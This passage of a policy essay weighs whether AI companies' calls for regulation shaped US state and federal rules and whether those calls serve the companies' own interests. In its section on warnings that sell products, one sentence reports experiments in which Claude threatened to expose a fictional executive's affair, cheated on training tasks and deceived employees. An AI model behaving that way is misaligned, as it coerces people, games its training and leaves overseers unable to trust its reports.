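| Amodei, June 2026 | Compulsory outside testing and a power to block models | A testing clause in a Massachusetts Senate bill, without the power | Not yet law | 6 weeks |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | An industry-funded body to review models | White House review of a similar plan | No | 3 days |
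| Amodei, September 2026 | Embedded evaluators and limits on pace | The White House accord, with auditors but no limits | No | 17 days |
| Amodei, Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Limits on pace or capability | None by 5 December | – | – |

The quickest results are not binding. Biden's order was binding and fairly quick, but it lasted less than 15 months because one president can revoke another's orders. SB 53 is harder to undo, but it came 14 months after Anthropic's letter. At the growth rates Amodei gave the Senate in 2023, the power of the best models would multiply by 8 to 33 in that time, so legislators who start with current models would end up regulating much stronger ones.

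### What would count as influence

If a company influenced a rule, the rule should resemble what the company asked for, and officials should cite the company when they explain it. The rule should also have been unlikely to pass without the company's help. That last condition matters most and is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe how the vote would have gone without the company's support.

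SB 53 is the law the calls are most likely to have changed. It follows Anthropic's 2024 letter closely, and the Assembly committee quoted the company's endorsement. But Senator Wiener was working on frontier AI before Anthropic wrote the letter, and the legislature had already passed his stricter bill with only lukewarm support from the company. Anthropic therefore probably influenced the law's content more than whether California passed one. Its endorsement may still have helped persuade Governor Newsom, who had vetoed the stricter bill, which most of the industry opposed.

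The resemblance between the bills and the companies' calls is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the California bill with similar ones in New York and Michigan and noted that leading companies already published some of what the bills would require. A legislator could have written such a bill from the companies' websites, without being lobbied. The companies would then have influenced the bill through their practice rather than their calls.

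*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI models, a set of promises that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a disclosure framework that Anthropic wrote for legislators. Under all nine, developers are to write and publish a safety framework, and assess and reduce risks. Anthropic's is the only one without security measures, such as protecting trained parameters from theft. SB 53 covers security, so its drafters did not simply copy Anthropic's framework.

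CSIS attributes the similarity to what it calls coevolution. The same few companies, researchers and campaign groups advised governments on both sides of the Atlantic between 2023 and 2025. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the work on the European code. This explanation is plausible, but comparing the texts cannot establish who persuaded whom. Lobbying totals cannot establish it either, because they measure effort rather than results. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that AI came to dominate technology lobbying in Washington in 2025, yet the companies' main request that year, a ban on state AI laws, lost by 99 votes to 1.

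Changes between drafts of a bill are better evidence, because they show what legislators gave up and when. By that measure, the industry has been more successful at removing provisions from bills than at adding them.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. The first version required outside audits, protected whistleblowers and barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some cheap models made by distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one). The final law dropped all of these provisions. According to CSIS, it adopts the thresholds in California's SB 53 of 10²⁶ computing operations and $500 million in revenue. It is stricter than SB 53 in one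 respect, giving developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the removal of the audits to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. California had also dropped mandatory audits from SB 53 before passing it.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028, the leading developers must have an independent auditor check each year that they follow their own safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill. NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it, arguing that there were no certified auditors, settled methods or agreed standards. The NYU Stern Center replies that the delay until 2028 leaves time to develop them, and that a law is what creates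 demand for auditors.

The three states come close to a natural experiment, because the same audit requirement failed in two of them and then survived in the third, where two of the largest developers supported it. But by then Anthropic had also announced Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, and the model's hacking ability had alarmed officials across the country. Either the endorsements or the alarm could have saved the requirement. Amodei has written that Anthropic helped to pass all three laws, which is probably true, but he is not a neutral source.

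Companies also give up little by supporting the Illinois audit, because it checks whether they do what they said they would do, not whether that is enough. The NYU Stern Center quotes one framework's promise that "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could find a company had broken.

### Massachusetts

A proposal in Massachusetts would go further and has split the developers who agreed about Illinois. On 24 July the state Senate passed a $575 million economic development bill that included rules on frontier AI. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that independent reviewers would have to assess the catastrophic risks of leading models at least once every 120 days. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development.

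Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill the "clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI prefers the Illinois approach. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. He also warned that the reviews would delay models that defend against cyberattacks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google sides with OpenAI.

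Fowler's comparison is fair about the cost, but brakes and wipers wear out slowly, whereas a developer may replace its best model several times between annual audits. The warning about delay is less convincing. As Ryan describes it, the clause calls for a review every 120 days but wouldn't force a company to wait for a good result before releasing a model, though a company might choose to.

The clause resembles Anthropic's June framework, which asked for outside evaluation of models and a published review. An earlier Massachusetts bill had made outside assessment optional, so the state's proposed requirements grew stronger at about the time Anthropic began asking for more. The sponsor, Senator Barry Finegold, gives a different reason, telling an event in the autumn that regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth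 and guardrails can coexist*). Anthropic's logo was on the event's backdrop, which suggests friendly relations but is little evidence of who drafted the clause, which the Senate had passed two months before.

The House version of the bill contains no AI rules. Six legislators, including Finegold, have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). They had not finished by 3 December. Unless both chambers pass the same text by 5 January 2027, the bill will expire when the session ends.

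Success would be the best evidence so far that Anthropic can help win a rule that its largest competitors oppose. Failure would be weaker evidence that it can't, because the same bill contains disputed measures on other subjects, and the House's chief negotiator has said that legislators may not finish all 12 bills in conference.

### The incident hotline with China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The announcement came two weeks after Amodei asked for cooperation with authoritarian governments, but the timing alone does not show that his request influenced the agreement.

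Anthropic's call for a hotline came too late to be the origin of this policy. Officials were already discussing an emergency channel in May 2026, before Trump's visit to China. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper report from that month, attributes the discussions to alarm in both capitals over Mythos. American and Chinese officials had already held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, but it did not continue after the change of president. Anthropic did affect this policy, but it did so by building an alarming model and describing what it could do, not by asking for a hotline.

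Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two governments would also share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could eventually help with the verification that any joint slowdown would need. The channel is still mostly an intention. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that shortly before the leaders met in Shenzhen, public statements still did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

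After that meeting, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement does not limit what AI companies build. Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same week, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

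### Incidents, legislators, campaigners and voters

Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face explain the federal government's actions in 2026 better than any essay does. The administration had spent 2025 fighting AI rules. It began to consider reviewing new models only after Mythos, and quarrels between officials then delayed the plan, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). The accord followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents. Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his reasons for speaking, so the attack may have prompted both his call and the accord. His essay could still have affected the details, since the accord's outside auditors are a weaker version of the evaluators he called for.

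California and New York passed the first state laws in 2025, so incidents cannot explain them. Persistent legislators are a better explanation. Wiener introduced a second bill after a veto, and the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, Alex Bores, is a computer scientist who did not need a company to explain the subject to him. Legislators also borrow from each other. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* repeats, nearly word for word, much of SB 53's list of what a safety framework must cover. A company that helped to shape one state's law may therefore influence the next state's without doing anything further.

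Campaign groups also deserve some of the credit. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, and CSIS found that many of the same civil society organisations, some of which share funders, worked on both the state bills and the European code. These groups wanted stricter laws than they got, so they help explain why the bills existed but not why they became milder.

Public opinion favours AI rules in general. Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026) reported growing support for regulation in April, while Congress was stalled and the White House was pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop their bills. Public support had not been enough to change federal policy. It is also too general to explain specific provisions such as a 72-hour deadline or a computing threshold, which are where to look for a company's influence.

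### Do only disclosure rules pass?

CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed and that milder ones, close to what the industry already did, became law. The six state bills it studied fit this pattern. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 became law, SB 1047 failed, and the other two were still pending when the study ended in June. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York do not include the power to shut a model down completely, which was one of SB 1047's most disputed provisions.

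Two governors account for much of this pattern, though. Legislators in California and New York voted to forbid dangerous releases when they passed SB 1047 and the original version of the RAISE Act. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and changes negotiated with Governor Hochul removed the ban from the RAISE Act. These two failures are some evidence that such limits are hard to enact, but they do not show that legislators will refuse to vote for them.

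Europe is a clearer exception, because the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lets the European Commission demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and fine the company if it refuses. American executives deserve little credit for this, since OpenAI had lobbied to soften the Act.

The United States has also limited releases, but without passing a law to do so. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that by July the newest models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had received the government's go-ahead before wide release. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described the approach as a series of interventions without clear rules. American legislatures have therefore enacted only disclosure and one kind of audit, while officials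 have restricted releases case by case. That may be worse for a company than a licensing law, under which it would at least know what it had to prove.

No limit on the pace of AI development has become law. But Amodei published his proposed speed limit only on 30 November, and a week of inaction is no evidence that legislators would reject it.

### Do the warnings now put lawmakers off?

In 2023 senators praised Altman for asking them to regulate him. But by October 2026, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), some lawmakers and White House advisers wanted AI executives to stop talking and build safe products. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, found it hard to imagine a group more out of touch with ordinary Americans than AI executives. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary".

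Some of this anger is about Anthropic's conduct rather than its warnings. Amodei attended the White House meeting in September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had affected government websites, and the company told officials on 8 October. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic says it briefed the government once its reviews were complete. Soon afterwards the company proposed a federal safety bill that defined a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths and would have overridden state AI laws, which Anthropic had opposed doing without strong federal rules. One of its senior policy officials then backed away from parts of the bill. The complaint about the 50-death threshold was a little unfair, since California's law contains a similar one, but Anthropic gave legislators a reason to wait by revising its own bill within weeks.

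Politicians can also dislike the executives without opposing regulation. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, told Curi, "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe," which is an argument for regulation. Senator Chris Murphy wants Democrats to campaign on the industry's political money, data centres and protection for workers and children. Such hostility could lead to more laws, but on subjects the executives did not choose.

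Curi's evidence consists of interviews, some of them anonymous, and includes no example of a vote that the warnings changed. The lack of federal law may also reflect Congress's wider difficulty in regulating technology. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) noted in April that Congress had stalled on privacy and social media too, where executives' predictions of catastrophe are not blamed for the delay.

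### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation and that some senators want a special committee on AI. Governors who had promised tougher rules for data centres also won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Their wins will encourage members of both parties to act on AI, though not necessarily on frontier models.

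Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote, so Democrats will need Republican support to get a bill to Trump. He could then veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

A federal law would most likely come from a trade. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state AI laws, but a Democratic Congress would want something in return. Democrats could offer limited preemption in exchange for mandatory testing. Anthropic's October bill combined federal safety rules with preemption, and the backlash showed how unpopular preemption is. Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed, which would please the states but give Trump much less of what he has asked for.

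## Whether the calls serve the companies that make them

Many industries have asked for rules, and some have made a lot of money from them. Economists who study regulation would therefore be less surprised than VandeHei and Allen that AI companies are asking for limits. VandeHei and Allen find it remarkable because they think most businesses have always fought limits on competition.

### How a rule can reward the firms it binds

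George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek out regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He listed four things an industry can get from government: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, control over prices and help against substitute products. Butter producers, for example, wanted to suppress margarine. Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, and found stricter limits where trucks competed more directly with railways.

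The Daily Economy's *Rethinking Regulatory Capture* gives the usual explanation of why industries get their way with regulators. A regulated firm has a lot at stake in a rule, while each member of the public has little, so the firm tries harder to influence it. The article also quotes the economist Randall Holcombe, who thinks the firms themselves end up captured because officials can threaten to stop protecting them.

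Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a way to profit without controlling the regulator in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a firm sells 100 units at $10 each and makes them for $8, for a profit of $200. A new rule adds 50 cents to its cost per unit and $2 to its rivals', and the market price rises to $11. If the firm still sells 100 units, its profit rises to $250 despite its higher costs, and customers pay for the gain through the higher price. If the price had risen by only 30 cents, the firm's profit would have fallen to $180.

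Bruce Yandle's 1983 article on bootleggers and Baptists, which Marc Andreessen adapted to AI, was about laws that close liquor shops on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers got a day without legal competition. Yandle explained why some rules pass and last but didn't judge whether they are good. A Sunday closing law might both reduce drunkenness and enrich bootleggers. Andreessen sorted people into one group or the other, but the head of an AI company can belong to both.

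Since motives are hard to see, some researchers look at what a promise costs the company making it. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a Georgetown University study by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, applied this idea to AI. It distinguished between costs a company has already paid, costs it has committed to paying later, costs it can recover over time, and public promises that would be embarrassing to break. One of its examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until a competitor had released something similar. The decision is more convincing than a speech because Anthropic gave up an early place in the market, but few people noticed it at the time, so it did little to reassure anyone. Toner was on OpenAI's board when the study appeared, and its favourable account of a competitor angered Altman.

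### Who pays for compliance

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies like Anthropic could afford independent testing. Whether this is true depends partly on whether the law exempts smaller companies. Suppose, for illustration, that testing, reports and audits cost any developer $20 million a year. Without an exemption, a small company might be unable to pay. If the law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, small companies would avoid the cost, and the companies still covered would spend at most 4% of their revenue on it.

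| Yearly revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% of revenue | Nothing |
| $499 million | 4% | Nothing |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without an exemption, the rule would probably ruin the smallest company and barely affect the largest. With the threshold, the largest pays $20 million and the smallest is exempt, but the burden shifts to mid-sized companies. A developer with revenue of $600 million pays 33 times as large a share of its revenue as the leader does, and one that grows from $499 million to $501 million owes $20 million for $2 million of extra sales. A charge that rose gradually with revenue would avoid that jump.

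SB 53 uses this threshold for its heaviest duties, and Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption. A company trying to crush startups would not have proposed it, but those duties would still apply to a startup that became a serious competitor. Frazier suggests judging exemptions by what AI companies experience in practice, not by what is promised in a bill. He also warns that expensive or vague rules could concentrate power in a few firms, a danger Amodei himself writes about.

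The case against Anthropic is stronger for open-weight models, which resemble Stigler's margarine. The Washington Examiner argues that suppressing them would push customers towards paid services like Anthropic's. Compulsory testing would not ban open models, but failing a test would be worse for their developers. Anthropic can add a filter to its service and retake the test, while the developer of an open model has to make the model safe even after other people have altered it. Compulsory testing would help Anthropic's business even if the danger that justified it were real.

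### A speed limit has different winners

Compliance costs weigh most on small companies, whereas a limit on pace restrains whichever company is moving fastest. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that supporters should separate the types of pacing and work out the politics of each. As long as "pacing" stays vague, he expects opponents to attack things nobody wants and supporters to promise benefits that would never arrive.

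If companies must wait before using a new model to help build the next one, who benefits depends on whose models have to wait. In a hypothetical race, a rival finishes an equally good model 90 days after the leader. Each company needs 120 days to build its next model, or 165 days if it must wait 90 days before using its newest model to help. The wait adds only 45 days because work continues with an older model. The table counts days from when the leader finished its current model.

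| | No rule | Every company waits | Only a model that advances the frontier triggers a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's next model | Day 120 | Day 165 | Day 165 |
| Rival's equivalent | Day 210 | Day 255 | Day 210 |
| Leader's second new model | Day 240 | Day 330 | Day 330 |
| Rival's equivalent | Day 330 | Day 420 | Day 330 |
| Leader's remaining advantage | 90 days | 90 days | None |

In the last column, only the leader waits for the sake of everyone's safety, and it loses its lead after two models. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait works this way because it applies to models that advance the frontier. If every company waits, the lead stays at 90 days, but the leader would have the best model to itself for a smaller share of the time, 90 days in every 165 instead of 90 in every 120. In return, each company would pay for about two new models a year instead of three.

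That saving could be worth more than the lost sales.

### Tabarrok's objection and Doctorow's answer

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, argued in a September 2026 blog post, *What regulatory capture actually looks like*, that capture does not explain a call for a pause. The history of captured industries supports him. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new major carriers in 40 years. The existing airlines benefited from the board keeping competitors out, but they did not ask it to stop their own flights.

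The best reply comes from the writer Cory Doctorow, who argues in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026) that customers can easily change chatbots. Makers of AI gadgets told him they could switch suppliers with a click. A company that has just spent a fortune on a model therefore has to start paying for the next one before a rival overtakes it. In his view, the companies would all be better off if they stopped developing new models, but a private agreement to stop would break antitrust law. A government that believed AI threatened human survival could permit such an agreement.

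Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on new models just to keep their customers. If both cut this to $5 billion, neither loses customers and each saves $5 billion. So a company can profit from a pause that also binds its competitors, and Tabarrok's objection does not prove that the people asking for one are sincere. Dayen (2026), in *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?*, agrees that slowing down is in Anthropic's and OpenAI's financial interest. He adds that it would hurt their suppliers and the financiers who profit from rapid construction.

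Doctorow's account has weaknesses. By his own figures, Chinese open-weight models are only about four months behind, and customers could switch to those too. The cartel he describes would therefore need a ban on Chinese models, which Amodei says he has never sought. Amodei's chip controls would slow Chinese developers but would not remove models that anyone can already download. He also opposes a full pause, which would save the most money. Anthropic delayed training and stopped releasing frontier models to the public before its competitors had agreed to anything, whereas a company that wanted a cartel would wait for them to agree first.

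Spending on computing power also fits Doctorow's theory badly. Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, calls it "the real variable to watch" and notes that the race to invest was intensifying despite talk of a pause. Cowen, who shares a blog with Tabarrok, agrees with him that the standard theory of capture doesn't apply. He thinks Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe the world would be better off if their own company won. In his view, they want power more than money, and they worry about safety but worry more about losing.

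Cowen's theory explains why the leaders warn and race at the same time, but it is hard to refute because it allows for almost any mixture of the two. Rising investment in computing power does not by itself show that a company is training new models faster, since computing power also runs existing models for customers. Cowen has disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board.

### What each account predicts

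Neither account predicts that a company will stop unilaterally or refuse to make money. They differ on other points.

| | If the aim is to hold back competitors | If the leaders mean what they say |
|---|---|---|
| When the warnings began | After the leader had a business to protect | Before |
| Who else is worried | Mainly people with a stake in the leading companies | Independent experts as well |
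| Small developers | The rules burden them | The rules spare them unless their models are dangerous |
| Restraint before rivals agree | None that costs much | Some, within what competition allows |
| When a rule is about to bind the company | The leader softens or drops the request | The leader keeps asking |

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives strong evidence on the first two points. Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he said he hoped AI developers could learn to cooperate on safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who outlined a coalition of labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

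Scott Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics without ties to companies. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Some people have also risked money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

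Alexander concludes that the stories about a corporate plot are "clearly false". He is right that the companies did not invent the fear, but they could still use it, and a person who has worried about AI since 2013 may still prefer remedies that suit his business. Alexander's evidence does more to show that Amodei sincerely believes in the danger than to justify the details of any bill.

Altman does badly on the last point in the table. He called for licensing in 2023, when it would not have covered OpenAI's products, and had dropped the idea by 2025, when OpenAI's models were much closer to needing a licence. His November 2026 proposal may be a real change, but it does not yet bind OpenAI to anything.

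Amodei's requests have mostly become more demanding as Anthropic has grown. This could be because he sees the danger getting closer or because the company can afford more compliance every year, so the trend does little to show which explanation is right. Anthropic's retreats are more informative. In 2024 it objected to letting California sue before any harm had occurred, and in February 2026 it dropped a promise that might have stopped its own training. It gave reasons for both, but both left it freer to compete.

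### Lobbying and election money

Lobbying totals are weak evidence of motive, because a company spends the same amount whether it is sincere or not. In 2025 Meta disclosed about $26 million in federal lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about $3 million each. These sums also cover unrelated subjects, such as copyright and energy. The companies' policy requests are better evidence. In 2025 most large developers supported a ban on state AI laws, but Anthropic opposed it.

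Most of the industry's political effort that year went into preventing rules, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI regulation is an industry project. Stigler would expect an industry to welcome rules that protect it. His theory could still apply to one company that gains at the others' expense, as in Salop and Scheffman's example. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race between policymakers and the industry, which gains political influence as it grows. If this is right, companies that dislike regulation benefit from delay, because they will have more political influence when legislators act.

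AI investors, executives and companies have also funded opposing sides in elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports a single national framework instead of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman were among its main backers. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

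Anthropic's gift was small for a company of its size. At its average rate for the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned that much in about five hours. The gift is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, though it supported candidates who might vote for tests and audits of Anthropic. It also made the company some powerful enemies in Washington, which may have hurt Anthropic more than the expense did.

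Brockman's position is harder to explain. In November 2026 he and Altman called for shared limits on AI, and OpenAI had praised New York's AI law that July. Yet Brockman had helped fund a campaign against Bores, the legislator who sponsored it. He gave the money personally, and he could want strong federal rules while opposing state ones. But a politician considering an AI safety bill would learn more from what happened to Bores than from Brockman's memo.

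### The stock market filing

Anthropic's plan to sell shares has made its warnings look more suspicious. It published its June post about an option to slow AI development days after filing confidentially for the sale. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions critics who call such warnings "doom marketing", meaning that the company advertises its products by calling them dangerous. Karpf points out that Anthropic was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market as it prepared to go public.

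The public filing of 26 October is better evidence than an essay, because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors. Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, so a long pause would be extremely expensive for the company. This counts against the theory that it secretly wants a pause, but it also gives its leaders a strong reason to decide that a pause is unnecessary.

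The filing also bears on the founders' personal motives. Fortune's October report on the share structure found that Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. A founder who keeps a fifth of a fortune this size will still be very rich, but the pledge makes greed a less complete explanation. But the founders can give the shares away without losing their votes, and a single share held through their company carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Cowen's theory would predict this promise to give up money while keeping control.

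Critics have made similar claims of power-seeking on much weaker evidence. According to Fortune, the investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". The account is second-hand and its sources are unnamed, and predicting such an outcome, even correctly, would not show that Amodei wanted it.

### Warnings that sell the product

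A model described as capable enough to threaten humanity also sounds capable enough for business tasks such as accounting. Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview worked as publicity because banks and software companies learned from it that Anthropic had a model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws.

Warnings about misbehaviour are poor advertising to businesses that want a reliable assistant. Anthropic has published experiments in which Claude threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair, cheated on its training tasks and deceived the company's employees. Such warnings are therefore better evidence of sincerity than warnings about ability, although a reputation for honesty may help sales in the long run.

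Quartz noted that Amodei published his January essay on the day Claude was updated, and called the timing "marketing-grade". The timing proves little, because AI companies release updates so often that almost any date would be close to one.

The more persuasive evidence is revenue that Anthropic gave up. It held back its first model, refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, kept Mythos Preview from the public and stopped general releases of new frontier models in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI also delayed its Astra model and paused some training. Each decision may also have had a commercial benefit, such as avoiding an expensive accident. Outsiders cannot tell how much money either company lost, and both kept growing. These choices show some willingness to give up revenue for safety, but not how much either company would give up if doing so risked its place among the leaders.

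### The same test for the opponents

Nvidia's interest in selling more chips is at least as clear as Anthropic's interest in selling Claude. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes a slowdown and new AI laws, defends open models and has long argued for selling more chips to China, all positions one would expect from the head of a company that sells chips.

Huang has also given up little to support his view that the danger is exaggerated. He wants product liability to discipline careless AI companies, but courts would normally hold the model's developer responsible rather than the chipmaker, so his remedy would cost Nvidia almost nothing. An offer to help pay for damage done by models trained on Nvidia's chips would be a better sign of confidence.

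Andreessen Horowitz makes money if its startups grow quickly, and it has spent heavily on opposing rules that might slow them. Accusing other companies of regulatory capture can help a firm in that position. The essay *Reverse Regulatory Capture* describes how an industry can block regulation by complaining that other firms have captured it. The complaint is especially likely to persuade people who distrust big companies, even when it comes from other big companies.

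These interests don't make Huang or Andreessen wrong. Dismissing Huang's argument about openness because he has an interest in chip sales would also mean dismissing Amodei's argument for testing because he has an interest in closed models.

The companies' interests also overlap, despite their public quarrel. Free Systems' *AI's TACO Trade* reports that Google has committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic has also secured about 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity based on Google's chips, starting in 2027, and Amazon remains its main cloud supplier. A rule that slowed Anthropic would therefore help Google's Gemini models but could hurt Google's investment and chip business. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, so Google's position, unlike Nvidia's, can't be inferred from its interests.

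Some critics of Anthropic have no obvious stake in the outcome. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big companies don't need to capture these rules because they originated them. Both object to who writes the rules, an objection that holds even if every executive is sincere.

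The concern that these calls serve the companies is serious because the companies know far more about their models than the government does. *Technological Capture*, a paper by Elettra Bietti and Anne Bellon, argues that control over information and digital infrastructure gives technology companies a new kind of influence over law. According to the abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture* (2026), officials increasingly depend on these companies. Washington's response to Mythos is an example, since Anthropic built the model, tested it and told officials what it could do. A government with its own skilled testers would rely less on a company's account of the danger, which the company might exaggerate or hide.

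### How a call can be both sincere and profitable

A company that believes in a safety practice usually adopts it before asking for a law. By then it has already paid most of the cost, so the law mainly burdens competitors that have not adopted the practice. Karpf complains, correctly, that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. This gives Anthropic an advantage, but a sincere company would have the same advantage, because otherwise it would be asking others to do what it will not do itself.

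A binding rule that ends a race to the bottom can also leave every company better off, so the fact that a company would profit from such a rule is not evidence that it supports the rule in bad faith. A factory owner who wants to stop polluting a river, but can afford to only if other factories stop too, has both a moral and a financial reason to support a law against the pollution.

Self-interest can still affect which remedies a sincere person finds convincing. Amodei has a good safety reason for preferring capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. But Anthropic has also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power that a cap could prevent it from fully using. Amodei may never have given this any weight, and nobody outside the company can find out. Legislators can compare the two policies without knowing his motives, as long as they also take advice from people who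 have no such commitments.
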